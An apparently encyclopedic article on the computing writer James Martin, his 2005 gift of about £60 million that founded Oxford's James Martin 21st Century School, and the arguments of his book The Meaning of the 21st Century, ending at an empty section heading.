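# James Martin and the founding of the James Martin 21st Century School at Oxford

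## James Martin before the gift

James Martin (1933–2013) was a British writer and consultant on computing. In June 2005 he gave the University of Oxford about £60 million to found the James Martin 21st Century School. The School, renamed the Oxford Martin School in autumn 2010, funds research on problems too broad for one academic discipline. It matters to the study of large-scale risk because it helped start the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on human extinction and advanced AI.

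A benefaction is a large charitable gift, here to a university. An endowment is money that the recipient invests so that it can spend the income each year without spending the capital. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Physics, IBM and the seminar business

Martin came from Ashby-de-la-Zouch, a small town in Leicestershire, and won a scholarship to study physics at Keble College, Oxford. *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) gives his years there as 1952 to 1956. According to a MoneyWeek obituary, he arrived in 1950, but he was still sixteen when that academic year began, so Garner's dates seem more reliable. He also sat in on philosophy lectures by Bertrand Russell and Isaiah Berlin, and half a century later he complained that students no longer went to lectures outside their subject.

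After military service in Cyprus, Martin joined IBM in 1959, and the company sent him to the United States. He recalled in an interview with Santamaria, in *The Time Is Now*, that he worked there on computers that exchange data over telephone lines. The first such networks were military. IBM's SAGE system linked radar sites to large computers that helped direct interceptor aircraft. The company's first commercial network was Sabre, the passenger reservation system for American Airlines, and Martin was a programmer on it. *A man always thinking ahead*, in the Royal Gazette, credited him with developing both Sabre and the British Airways booking system BOADICEA, but his own more modest account of his work on Sabre is easier to believe.

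Martin was already arguing that linked computers would change the world. By his account, the president of IBM's international business spent all of Boxing Day 1962 questioning him about whether the idea was serious or nonsense, and what IBM's part would be if it was serious.

By 1970 Martin was teaching and writing at IBM's internal think tank in New York, across the road from the United Nations. Williamson (2013), in *Dr James Martin*, quotes him recalling that at cocktail parties there, the UN delegates knew nothing of what was happening in technology and the computer experts "had no vision beyond our own world". The complaint he later brought to Oxford was similar, though he made these remarks in hindsight.

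Martin wrote many textbooks in these years, and eventually 104 by his own count, according to The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda is well-placed to ride out the 'make or break' century*. The School's memorial notice, Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013), describes him as the best-selling author on computing for 25 years. He seems to have earned more from lecturing. In 1977 he took a year off from IBM, wrote *The Wired Society* and ran a series of seminars for executives, the James Martin World Seminars. He earned a million dollars that year and never returned to IBM. MoneyWeek attributes the million to the book. The Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* attributes it to the lectures, which is more plausible for a single year's income, and Williamson counts both. For about the next 25 years he toured the world lecturing to business audiences.

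Martin also built companies. *James Martin's vision of the future*, a pre-2000 profile in the Royal Gazette, dates two of them, KnowledgeWare and James Martin and Associates, to 1978. From 1983 he worked on computer-aided systems engineering (CASE), software that helps map out a business's processes and then writes much of the program code to run them. Texas Instruments eventually bought James Martin and Associates, and Sterling bought KnowledgeWare. The remaining consultancy, James Martin & Co, grew again. Huntington, in *Profile*, put it at nearly 700 consultants, 28 offices and revenues approaching $90 million. These figures are for the company, not Martin's own wealth, but they make the size of his 2005 gift less mysterious than newspapers found it at the time.

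According to *The wired society*, Dearlove's interview for London Business School, Martin also advised the British government on restructuring telecommunications and on the future of the Post Office, and sat on the software advisory board of the US Department of Defense. The trade paper *Computerworld* once ranked him fourth among the 25 people who had most influenced computing.

### *The Wired Society* and its forecasts

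Martin's reputation as a forecaster rests mainly on one book, *The Wired Society*. Accounts date it to 1977 or 1978. Its library record gives 1978, but its Library of Congress number begins with 77, which suggests that Martin wrote it and cataloguing began in 1977. A second edition appeared in 1981 as *Telematic Society*. Almost every account mentions that the book was a Pulitzer Prize nominee. This is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because publishers enter books for the prize themselves and the organisers have announced finalists only since 1980.

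The Los Angeles Times gives the fullest list of what Martin foresaw in it: a planet networked by personal computers, with fax machines, telecommuting, electronic commerce and cable networks that worked as electronic "highways". All of these came about. Three of them can be compared with what other people knew or expected at the time, to judge how much foresight they took.

Personal computers were already on sale when Martin wrote, although MoneyWeek says they still belonged to science fiction. Rheingold, in *Tools for Thought*, describes how *Popular Electronics* put the Altair, a build-it-yourself computer priced at $420, on its cover in January 1975. Its maker hoped for 200 orders that year and received more than that in the first post after the issue appeared. Martin was therefore extrapolating from a hobbyists' market that was two or three years old. Predicting that it would lead to a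 worldwide network still took foresight, and he had been arguing for the network half of the idea since at least 1962.

Martin's idea of electronic highways was less original. *Wired Words*, an essay on the history of the idea, traces the utopian hopes for a "cable revolution" to 1968–1974. Martin was right that high-capacity networks would reach the home, but others were already discussing the idea.

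Several other well-informed writers shared Martin's expectations about working from home and electronic mail. Thornburg (1981), in *Computers And Society*, reviewed some of their recent books. Alvin Toffler expected many people to work from home. Christopher Evans expected electronic mail to replace the post and electronic payment to replace cash. Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, who had been running studies of computer conferencing since 1970, thought computer terminals would be as necessary as telephones within 10 to 20 years. Martin's book came out before most of these or at about the same time, so he was not copying them.

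The lists of Martin's forecasts are also selective. They come largely from obituaries and from the School he paid for, and they record his successes; nobody seems to have counted the forecasts that proved wrong. The Oxford Martin School's biography, *Dr James Martin*, adds the decline of printed newspapers, rolling news, mobile phones, online dating and "designer" babies, drawn from his more than a hundred books.

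At least one of Martin's forecasts did badly. In June 2005 he told Garner he was certain that everybody would be working less within 20 years. That date has passed, and full-time work is still the norm. Newman (2010), in *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, pointed out that social scientists in the 1960s had also wrongly predicted an age of leisure by the end of the century. But Martin told Newman that in 30 years machines would do 80 per cent of existing jobs better and more cheaply than people, which could bring mass unemployment but also far more free time.

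He also told Newman that he had "no crystal ball" and simply followed the facts to their logical consequences. That method suits predictions about what a technology will be able to do, especially for someone who had helped to build an early version. It is less reliable for predicting how people will use the technology, which is what the leisure forecast required.

### From computing to civilisation

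Accounts of Martin's turn to larger questions usually begin with a lecture to executives in Hong Kong on 12 September 2001. He rewrote his talk overnight to address the previous day's attacks on New York and Washington. According to MoneyWeek, citing Ian Goldin, then the School's director, the audience asked only one question, about z/OS, IBM's new 64-bit operating system for mainframe computers. The Los Angeles Times describes it as the first question, rather than the only one. The question astonished Martin, who later said the episode made him see that he had to move from the details of technology to human survival.

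The story is perhaps slightly too neat, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because Martin had been writing about society at large for years. His 1987 book *Technology's crucible* set out to explore the "explosive impact of technology on society" over four decades, and by Goldin's account it contains a scenario of a major terrorist attack on New York. When the Royal Gazette profiled him before 2000, he was working on another book about social consequences and predicted that "human issues will become much more important". When he explained the School's origins to Santamaria in about 2010, he did not mention Hong Kong. He said he had gradually realised, over years of lecturing and meeting powerful people, that population, water, climate and inequality were all going to get worse. Most likely the lecture made a concern he already had more urgent.

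The Hong Kong audience exemplified Martin's other grievance, which was against specialists. He thought people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think about the setting in which they used them. He partly blamed universities. He told Garner that Oxford in his day encouraged students to attend lectures outside their subject, whereas students now spent all their time on one subject in pursuit of good grades. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) reports his view that university researchers had also become too specialised, and that a leading university should be doing the multidisciplinary thinking that humanity's biggest problems require.

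Martin sometimes overstated the lack of multidisciplinary research. He told an interviewer in 2011 that when he conceived the School there had been "almost no multidisciplinary research going on in universities". Yet the anthropologist Steve Rayner, who directed Martin's first institute at Oxford, had spent two decades building interdisciplinary programmes in the United States before he moved to Oxford in 2002, according to the speakers' biographies for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*. It would be fairer to say that such research was scattered and that academic careers rewarded other things. Martin told Santamaria that most academics take a doctorate in a single subject and then write for that subject's journals.

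### The first gifts to Oxford

Martin's giving to Oxford began with computer science. A donation from him supported Tony Hoare's chair from 1993 until Hoare retired in 1999, according to *Our history* by Oxford's Department of Computer Science. The post carried Martin's name when Oxford advertised for a successor in the Cambridge University Reporter (*James Martin Professorship of Computing*, 1999).

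In March 2004, Times Higher Education's *Student largesse* (2004) reported that Martin had promised £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, a sum that could pass £1 million a year in 20 years. The article called it the biggest donation to a British university by a former student.

The arithmetic is modest by the standard of what came next. To go from £670,000 to £1 million in 20 years, a payment has to grow by about 2 per cent a year:

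£670,000 × 1.02²⁰ ≈ £996,000

That rate matches the Bank of England's inflation target, so the institute could expect a steady income in real terms. At that rate, the payments would total roughly £16 million over the 20 years. The 2005 gift was nearly four times as large and arrived all at once.

The James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization belonged to Oxford's Saïd Business School. Rayner became its director and James Martin Professor of Science and Civilization. The institute had recently opened when Dearlove interviewed Martin for a piece that London Business School published in December 2004. Martin told Garner the following summer that he chose the subject because he wanted to know "what should be civilised behaviour in the 21st century" and how our children should behave. By then the institute was about to become part of the 21st Century School.

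He also had reasons for choosing Oxford beyond having studied there. He told Santamaria that he had looked at Harvard, Yale and other American universities and felt that a school there would be mostly engineering and would play down philosophy and the subtler effects on society. He said Oxford had more philosophers than any other university. In 2005 he told Garner much the same, that American universities would look for a technological solution and he wanted human ones. He held this view consistently, though it was an odd one for a man who had made his fortune from technology.

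### The meeting with John Hood

Garner traces the School to a conversation between Martin and John Hood, the New Zealander who became Oxford's vice-chancellor. They spoke in Bermuda, where Martin had a home. Writing in June 2005, Garner places the meeting "three years ago", before Hood took up the post.

Read literally, that means the middle of 2002, when Hood was still vice-chancellor of the University of Auckland and had no appointment at Oxford. His selection became public only in June 2003, when Times Higher Education noted that Congregation, the assembly of Oxford's academics and senior staff, had yet to approve it. Congregation then approved it, and Scoop, a New Zealand news site, gave his starting date as 1 October 2004.

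Martin's own account, from about 2010, fits a later meeting better. He told Santamaria that at about the time he decided on Oxford, the university got a new vice-chancellor with a background in business, who came to stay in Bermuda for a week. Together they worked out all the details of what the school might look like. (The published interview calls him "John Hewitt", which must be a slip for Hood.) Hood had more reason to spend a week planning an Oxford school when he was about to run Oxford than when he was running Auckland, so the visit seems most likely to have taken place between June 2003 and October 2004. But Garner was writing much nearer to the events, and the two men may well have met first in 2002 and planned the School later.

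The Hong Kong and Bermuda stories are compatible on either dating. The September 2001 lecture explains why Martin wanted an institution of this kind, and the meeting with Hood explains how Oxford came to build it on such a scale. Oxford had won Martin's support for the smaller institute before Hood arrived, since the March 2004 announcement came in the last months of Hood's predecessor, Sir Colin Lucas. Hood's contribution was to take up the larger plan as soon as he took office.

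Times Higher Education's *Oxford budget limits undermine quality status* (2004) reported that Hood, in his inaugural address that October, warned that Oxford lacked the income to remain a world-class university and called its budget the "most troubling challenge" it faced. Martin gave £60 million eight months later.

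## The 2005 gift and the design of the school

### How the money worked

The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* put the capital of Martin's endowment at £60 million and the income at about £3 million a year in perpetuity, a payout of 5 per cent:

£3 million ÷ £60 million = 0.05

The promise of an income "in perpetuity" would be met whether the income kept pace with inflation or only stayed the same in pounds. With inflation at 2 per cent, the investments have to return about 7 per cent a year for the capital to keep its purchasing power after a 5 per cent payout. If they return only 5 per cent and the School spends all of it, the capital stays at £60 million, but after 20 years the yearly £3 million buys only what £2 million bought at the start.

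CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, made the gift look far smaller than it was. Its article *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, which Times Higher Education reprinted in July 2005, described an "indefinite annual endowment of GBP 3 million", confusing the income with the capital. *Oxford looks to solve world's problems*, a short news report on the launch, gave both figures correctly.

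It is harder to establish who held and invested the £60 million. University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 25 of 2002* (2002) contains regulations for hundreds of trust funds that the university administers, including one for Martin's earlier institute but none in the School's name. Under the institute's regulation, University of Oxford's *Martin Institute for Science and Civilisation* (2002), the university spends money that it receives from a separate body, the James Martin Foundation for Science and Civilisation. So the foundation probably held the institute's capital and passed on a yearly sum, which would fit the £670,000 a year announced in 2004. Martin may have used the same arrangement for the School, but that is a guess. The School's absence from the list is weak evidence for it, because Oxford has amended the list many times since 2005.

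### Why the size of the gift varies in print

Published figures for the gift range from £60 million to £100 million, and exchange rates explain most of the difference. The Oxford Martin School's 2010 announcement, *Challenge success*, gives the endowment as $100 million. Journalists seem to have converted that sum into pounds at whatever rate applied when they were writing.

Martin pledged another $50 million in March 2009, when the pound was weak. Garner (2009), in *Tycoon gives Oxford £36m to tackle threat of climate change*, reported the pledge as £36 million, and at that rate the original $100 million comes to £72 million. The environmental news site edie put the original gift at £71 million, and newspapers that month printed £72.5 million and £74 million.

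By the spring of 2010 the pound had recovered somewhat. *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (Newman, 2010) gives $50 million as £32.6 million, so $100 million would be about £65 million. Two other reports from that year, Newman's interview with Martin and Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year*, give £66 million. The student newspaper Cherwell printed £65 million in 2013, when the exchange rate was close to its 2010 level. The £62 million in the wealth magazine Spear's implies a rate of $1.61 to the pound, which is also plausible for those years.

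The figures for the first gift are the least consistent. Guinnessy reported it in August 2005 as £60 million or $100 million, which implies $1.67 to the pound, but the pound was worth about $1.80 that summer. At that rate, $100 million was about £56 million and £60 million was about $108 million, so one of the figures was presumably rounded. The dollar figure appears to be the original, because the School uses it and Martin also made his 2009 pledge in dollars.

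Oxford Clarion's *Oxford's new billionaires* gives the largest figure, £100 million, and dates the gift to 2010, five years too late. The sum may be dollars misread as pounds, or it may combine the 2005 gift with the later pledge, since $150 million was worth about £98 million in 2010. At least one obituary dates the gift to 2004, probably through confusion with the promise to the earlier institute.

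### Was it Oxford's largest benefaction?

The School's website still makes the claim without a date. Oxford Martin School's *About Us* calls the gift "the largest benefaction made to Oxford in its history", and the School's biography of Martin adds that this history is more than 900 years long. Future of Food's *The Oxford Martin School* (2019), from another Oxford website, says only that the gift was the largest "at the time".

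The claim was right in 2005 if it means the largest single cash gift. The Independent wrote that only the Wolfson Foundation rivalled Martin. Wolfson had given £75 million, but over 40 years and to various projects. Wafic Saïd had given £20 million for the business school and £3 million more for its buildings, and Stephanie Shirley had given £10 million for the Oxford Internet Institute. Martin's gift was more than two and a half times Saïd's.

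The comparison across 900 years is much weaker because it ignores inflation. The same article mentions Cecil Rhodes's bequest, worth £3,345,000 in 1907. British prices had risen roughly 75-fold by 2005, so the bequest was worth about £250 million in 2005 money, four times Martin's gift. However, it went to a separate trust, which pays for the Rhodes scholarships, so it was arguably never a gift to the university.

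Since then, other donors have overtaken Martin even in cash. Oxford Clarion lists £75 million from Leonard Blavatnik's foundation for a school of government founded in 2010, and another £75 million from Michael Moritz for scholarships. Blavatnik's gift was larger than Martin's in both pounds and dollars, so Martin's record for a single gift lasted about five years. In 2019 Stephen Schwarzman, chairman of the investment company Blackstone, gave £150 million. ITPro's *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research* called that the largest single donation to any British university. Schwarzman's support has since grown to £185 million.

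In 2009 Cherwell called Martin Oxford's biggest donor in modern times. His two large gifts totaled $150 million, more than either Blavatnik or Moritz gave, so he probably kept that position until Schwarzman's gift, even after he lost the record for the largest single gift.

### What Martin wanted from the School

In his statement at the launch, Martin said that leading thinkers must commit time, energy and resources to problems "which could threaten the future of humanity itself". He said the School's goal was to ensure "a worthy future for new civilisations". On its own, the statement could describe an institute for studying human extinction.

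The School's subjects extended well beyond human extinction, which fell mainly to one of the new institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute. CORDIS, drawing on the School's first website, lists climate change, extreme inequality, population growth, food shortages, rapid technological change and war. The website also listed old dangers that could now kill more people than ever before, from influenza to earthquakes and tsunamis. Most of these could kill or impoverish millions of people without coming close to ending humanity.

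Martin's preference for human over technological solutions also shaped the list. He told Garner that he wanted researchers to study how climate change, new working practices and the gap between rich and poor countries would affect people, and to educate the public. His main worry about the climate was that melting ice from Greenland might disrupt the Gulf Stream and make Europe suddenly colder. If that happened in 10 years, he said, "we're in trouble", but with 50 years' warning people could do a lot to stop it. This is a reasonable argument for starting research early, even though he didn't know which date was nearer the truth.

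The preference is less convincing as a reason for choosing Oxford over an American university. Martin knew both countries, having spent far more of his life in America than in Britain, but he told Garner only that he had a "feeling" Britain would be better at this. He also thought Cambridge would be good at it. He had studied at Oxford and already paid for an institute there, which seems enough to explain the rest of his choice. As of 2005, he had given to no other institution. According to the Oxford Martin School, he later supported a centre in Monterey, California, that studies how to stop the spread of nuclear and other weapons.

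### The hub and the spokes

Oxford planned the School as a small permanent hub with replaceable spokes. The hub would have a director, a few administrators and about ten James Martin Fellows, some from Oxford and some from elsewhere. (*Oxford looks to solve world's problems* instead reports ten academics visiting each year, which would mean far more people over time.) The spokes were research institutes, each working on its own subject. To get money, an institute submitted a project outline with clearly defined objectives, and the School then funded it for three years.

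Martin's earlier institute was the only one without a three-year limit, presumably because it already had its own income from the foundation. CORDIS reported that it would also play a key role in bringing the other institutes' work together, which is unusual for a spoke because the hub normally does this.

The School had no building of its own at first. Grace Haydon, an Oxford press officer, told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way". Its researchers kept using their departments' offices and laboratories, so little of the £3 million had to be spent on premises. But people from different disciplines, whom the School existed to bring together, still worked in different places. *Reinventing the future at Oxford*, a visitor's account on the blog of the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting organisation in California, shows that the School soon had an office in St Ebbe's Street.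 It did not move into a permanent home, the Old Indian Institute on Broad Street, until October 2013.

The same visitor heard that the School hoped to become this century's equivalent of the Rhodes scholarships and train a group of future world leaders. The visitor thought it could quickly become the world centre for research on the future, "if they can get their act together".

### The first institutes and the first director

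*Ideas into Action*, the School's report on its first ten years (Scott and Stewart, 2015), lists ten programmes that began in 2005. The table gives the directors named in the report, some of whom took over later.

| Institute or programme | Directors | Years of School funding |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Policy Group, Environmental Change Institute | Diana Liverman | 2005–2008 |
| World Education Institute | Tom Benson, Angus Hawkins | 2005–2008 |
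| e-Horizons Institute | William Dutton, Paul Jeffreys | 2005–2009 |
| Institute for the Future of the Mind | Susan Greenfield | 2005–2011 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Nick Bostrom | 2005–2012 |
| Programme on the Ethics of Biosciences, later the Institute for Science and Ethics | Julian Savulescu | 2005–2012 |
| Institute for Emerging Infections | Rodney Phillips, Angela McLean, John Frater | 2005, continuing in 2015 |
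| Institute for Science, Innovation and Society (Martin's earlier institute under a later name) | Steve Rayner, Javier Lezaun | 2005, continuing in 2015 |
| International Migration Institute | Hein de Haas, Oliver Bakewell | 2005, continuing in 2015 |
| Oxford Institute of Population Ageing | Sarah Harper, George Leeson | 2005, continuing in 2015 |

The starting dates may be slightly early, since in June 2005 The Independent expected the research programmes to begin only in October 2006. Some of the institutes already had work under way. Garner reported that the School, then only days old, had a £7.2 million government contract on climate change. The contract was worth more than two years of the endowment's income, and one of the member institutes most likely brought it to the School.

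The mix of subjects fits what Martin told Garner. Migration, ageing, education and ethics are about people and societies, and even climate change entered the school through a policy group.

Oxford had promised to name a director in the summer of 2005, but the School did not get one for more than a year. Ian Goldin, a South African development economist, took up the post in September 2006, according to University of Waterloo's *Ian Goldin*. He had run the Development Bank of Southern Africa and advised Nelson Mandela. He came to Oxford from the World Bank, where he had been a vice-president since 2003. He stayed as director until 2016, according to University of Oxford's *Professor Ian Goldin*.

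Goldin was a natural choice if the School wanted governments to listen to it. He told Times Higher Education that his job was to "build bridges" between the institutes, between the School and the rest of Oxford, and between Oxford and academics elsewhere. He also wanted to create links with policymakers and to see Africa and other developing regions have a central say in debates on climate and migration. In effect, he took over the connecting role that the original plan had given Martin's earlier institute.

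By 2015 at least, the university had formal control of the School. A management committee, mostly the heads of Oxford's four academic divisions, oversaw its strategy and research funding, and there was also an advisory council of outside figures. Martin probably had more informal influence than this structure suggests. Goldin told Cherwell in 2013 that Martin had been "intimately involved with the school and our many programmes".

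### Three-year money for problems that last decades

An income of £3 million a year, split evenly among ten institutes, gives each £300,000 before any spending on the hub. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, that pays for three researchers at each institute. The whole income could instead have supported one permanent institute of about 30 people.

The main advantage of three-year grants was that they let the School keep starting new programmes. With the help of later donations, it funded 45 teams in its first decade. Permanent commitments to the first ten institutes would have used up the original income. In *Ideas into Action*, Goldin describes the School as a "kickstarter" for experimental research, and many of its early programmes had found independent funding by 2015.

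Other funders did contribute a lot, though the report seems to overstate how much. It says that the School raised and invested £50 million between 2005 and 2015, which helped researchers raise "a further £184m", and it calls this 268 per cent leverage. The two figures do not agree:

£50 million × 2.68 = £134 million

£50 million + £134 million = £184 million

So £184 million is almost certainly the total, including the School's own money, with £134 million coming from other funders. That also fits Goldin's statement that they had "more than tripled" the resources available. The ratio is still impressive, but some of the other funders' money might have gone to the same Oxford researchers anyway.

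Short-term funding discourages slow research. A researcher on a three-year contract has to start looking for the next job well before the end, and objectives set at the start favour questions that researchers can answer within the contract. But population ageing unfolds over decades, and work on preventing a rare catastrophe may never produce a visible result, because success means the catastrophe doesn't happen.

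The School's aim of backing projects that conventional funders would not support makes this worse. If those funders had good reasons for refusing, they were unlikely to change their minds after three years. Choosing more neglected subjects would therefore make it harder for the work to survive without the School's support.

In practice, the School funded most of its institutes beyond the three-year limit. Martin's earlier institute was exempt from the limit. Of the other nine, two lost their funding in 2008 and a third in 2009. The remaining six kept it for at least six years, and three of those still had it after ten. Their researchers could not have counted on renewal when they took the job, so it did not remove the disadvantages of short contracts. But nobody in 2005 could have known which of the ten subjects most deserved a permanent institute, and short grants with frequent renewal were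 probably better than choosing one.

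## The argument of The Meaning of the 21st Century

In *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (2006), published a year after the launch, Martin explained why such different subjects belonged in one school. *The $100 man* (The Independent, 2011) called the book a manifesto. To prepare it, Martin interviewed 70 or 80 scientists and public figures, including the astronomer Martin Rees, then President of the Royal Society, and James Lovelock, whose Gaia theory treats the Earth's life and climate as a single self-regulating system.

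### Into the canyon

Martin began by claiming that humanity was living off stocks it could not refill. He compared topsoil, underground water, fish and oil to cookies in a jar. He wrote that people were using 160 billion tons more water each year than rain replaced, enough to fill a line of trucks 300,000 miles long every day. That length is correct if each truck holds 20 tons and takes up a little over 70 feet of road.

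Martin thought the shortages would make one another worse. Falling water tables reduce harvests, and hunger leads to violence just as weapons of mass destruction are getting cheaper. The remedies also help one another. Martin looked for "leverage factors", small and politically achievable actions with large effects, such as teaching women in poor countries to read. Women who can read tend to have fewer children, so a cheap literacy programme also reduces future demand for water and grain.

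Martin pictured the century as a river canyon and humanity as a party of rafters. The current speeds up as technology accelerates, and the walls close in until mid-century, when the population is at its highest and resources are scarcest. He expected the population to peak then at about 8.9 billion and slowly decline, while clean energy replaced fossil fuels. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so the period of greatest strain now looks longer than he thought.

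Martin gave the job of steering to the young people then at school, whom he called the Transition Generation. They are now roughly 25 to 38 years old. He had little faith in the people in charge, because politicians thought about the next election and executives about the next quarter's results. But the Transition Generation will have to win elections and satisfy shareholders too. Martin replied that they were better informed and would bring long-term thinking into business. That doesn't explain how they would resist the incentives their parents gave in to.

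### Why technology creates a need for more technology

In the film that accompanied the book, Martin argued that advanced technology "causes us to need even more advanced technology in order to ..." (quoted in his New York Times obituary, *James Martin, Technology Consultant and Oxford Benefactor*, 2013). He rejected the "naïve view" that technology gives people mastery over nature.

Martin's argument starts with the Industrial Revolution. New machines let population and consumption grow far beyond what older methods could support. Going back to those methods would leave billions of people hungry, and carrying on with the present ones would ruin the climate and the soil. Martin concludes that the only solution is to move to cleaner energy and use water more efficiently.

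This argument is convincing for energy and food, where billions of people already depend on the old technology. It is much less convincing for weapons, since nobody needs new biological weapons to survive. Martin wanted to speed up the best technologies and suppress the worst, and he thought the choice would matter more as technology grew more powerful. Smallpox, which he discussed at length, is a good example. Vaccination had wiped out the natural disease by 1977. The Soviet Union then saw a military opportunity and built a facility that could make up to 100 tons of the virus a year.

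### The 17 challenges

*The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century* (Martin, 2007) condenses the book into a numbered list. The challenges fall into five subjects, though Martin did not group them himself.

| Subject | Challenges | What Martin proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The planet | Saving the Earth; sustainable lifestyles; protecting the biosphere; modelling the planet's systems | Sensors that feed computer models; marine reserves; protection for places with many endangered species; affluence that uses fewer resources |
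| Poverty, population and health | Reversing poverty; steadying population growth; dealing with globalism; conquering disease | The economist Jeffrey Sachs's nine steps against poverty; literacy and equality for women; help for failing states; sensors for airborne viruses |
| War and terrorism | Preventing all-out war; defusing terrorism | Dealing with people's reasons for becoming terrorists; cooperation between hostile cultures |
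| Human abilities and civilisation | Cultivating creativity; expanding human potential; planning an advanced civilisation; bridging the gap between skill and wisdom | Technology that speeds up learning; help for young entrepreneurs; asking now what kind of civilisation to build |
| Humanity's survival and nature | The singularity; existential risk; transhumanism | Technical controls on intelligent machines; care in changing human beings |

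In *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, a short notice of the book in a New Zealand management magazine, Le Pla counted 15 challenges rather than 17. A later printing of the book opens with a list of 16 "mega-problems", all of them dangers, whereas several of the 17 challenges are opportunities.

The seventeenth challenge comes closest to explaining why Martin paid for a school. He thought skill was growing much faster than wisdom, because skill makes people rich. In his view, the cleverest people were too busy with immediate problems to ask where their work was leading.

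### War and terrorism

Martin thought a world war could be worse than climate change, because one fought with modern nuclear and biological weapons could end civilisation. He was angry that religious leaders had not protested. Gordon MacDonald, a pastor who reviewed the book in Christianity Today's *Leader's Insight* (2007), quoted his complaint that the Catholic Church talked about condoms and the Anglicans about gay marriage, but on nuclear weapons "they were silent". The complaint is unfair, because Pope John XXIII called for a ban on nuclear weapons in 1963 and the American Catholic bishops published a long letter on the subject in 1983.

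In the 2007 list, Martin warned of such a war but did not say how to prevent it. He had more to say about terrorism. As weapons become cheaper and easier to build, a small group can cause damage that once only a state could. He believed that destitution led people to join such groups, and noted that extremist seminaries offered food. He therefore wanted rich countries to help the poorest ones until they could develop by themselves.

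That help would be worth giving anyway, but poverty explains only some terrorism. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 were mostly educated men from comfortable families. Martin also hoped that people would fight less as they got to know one another. Kirkus Reviews picked out his prediction that by 2050 "most of the world will be familiar with its diverse cultures". Rwanda, which Martin cited as a case of mass killing during a drought, is a counterexample, because Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and lived side by side before the 1994 genocide.

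### Existential risk and Rees's odds

Martin described an existential risk as one that could "terminate Homo sapiens". This is narrower than the usual definition, which also includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. His example was the release of a dangerous genetically modified pathogen. Following Rees, he also worried about large scientific experiments with a small chance of disaster, and about a lone maverick on a low budget who might start something uncontrollable. He compared humanity to a teenager learning to drive in a Lamborghini. He proposed a "Highway Code" for powerful technology but did not say who would write or enforce it.

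To show how serious the danger was, Martin reported that Rees rated the odds of Homo sapiens surviving the century as "no better than fifty-fifty". But in *Our Final Century* (2003), the book Martin cited, Rees gave those odds for "our present civilisation on Earth". A nuclear war, for example, could destroy present civilisation and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive to rebuild. Martin knew the distinction, because he added shortly afterwards that civilisation might not survive even if the species did. Rees may have put it differently when Martin interviewed him.

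People dropped another qualification as they repeated the odds. "No better than" sets an upper limit on the chance of survival, but in the 2007 list Martin changed it to "only a 50 percent chance". *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (2007), Microsoft Research's notice for a talk by Martin, begins with an unqualified 50-50 chance for humanity.

Both versions express Rees's informed judgement, and another well-informed scientist could reasonably have said 5 per cent. Rees did not estimate each danger separately and combine the results, and there are no past cases to count. Homo sapiens has survived natural hazards for about 3,000 centuries, so nearly all of a 50 per cent risk would have to come from technologies too new to have a track record.

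Martin did suggest how small risks might add up. He wrote that each dangerous experiment had a low probability of wiping out humanity, but that the combination had a relatively high one. This is possible. With 69 independent risks of 1 per cent each, the chance of escaping all of them is about even:

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

But he gave no such numbers, and in the same chapter he called this the least probable of his 16 problems, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description.

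He also asked readers to imagine technology accelerating for a thousand years. Sooner or later, he argued, it would become too dangerous to live with unless people learned to control it. If the risk stayed at 50 per cent a century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about one in a thousand:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The risk has to fall if humanity is to last. Martin thought the crisis would probably come in this century, but the argument does not prove that it will.

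### Machine intelligence and changes to human nature

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people design still more intelligent machines, and so on. Martin expected it some decades after 2007. He did not think such machines would resemble human minds. In a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, he called human intelligence broad but shallow, and machine intelligence narrow but potentially "miles deep".

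Martin warned that people could lose control even if the machines weren't hostile, because change would come too fast to direct. He wanted technical controls to ensure that machines "act in our best interests", which is roughly what researchers now call AI alignment, but he offered no method. He wrote that most of his 16 problems had technically easy solutions, with two exceptions that he didn't name in that chapter. Runaway computer intelligence is presumably one of those exceptions.

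Transhumanism is the use of technology to take human bodies and minds beyond their natural limits. Martin expected people to live longer, learn more and connect their brains to supercomputers. He saw two dangers: people might lose qualities that make them human, and those with the technology might leave everyone else far behind. The second danger follows from his forecast that most new wealth would go to countries that were already rich. He advised making the changes without "overall-negative consequences", but this advice includes no way to avoid them.

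### Why Martin was hopeful

Despite all this, Martin wrote that if he could live at any time he would choose to be a teenager now, in a country with good education. His most important reason was that young people would make more of a difference than at any other time. Economic growth also gave him hope. At 2.5 per cent a year, output per worker grows about 12-fold in a century:

1.025¹⁰⁰ ≈ 11.8

A world that rich could easily afford the remedies. Martin also blamed most of the problems on bad management, which he thought people knew how to fix because the best companies were so well run. That is a natural view for someone who had spent decades lecturing to executives. But companies manage well where they can make money, as he admitted, and preventing a war isn't profitable.

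He also trusted people to be resourceful once they could see a danger. He expected serious damage, and then a response. This is plausible for water shortages and climate change, which get worse over decades, but it fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Rees's odds should therefore have worried Martin more than they seem to have.

Martin's optimism was also conditional. He repeatedly distinguished what should be done from what was most likely to happen, and for the poorest countries he thought the likely outcome was "an inexorable spiral into worsening conditions".

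### The film and the reviews

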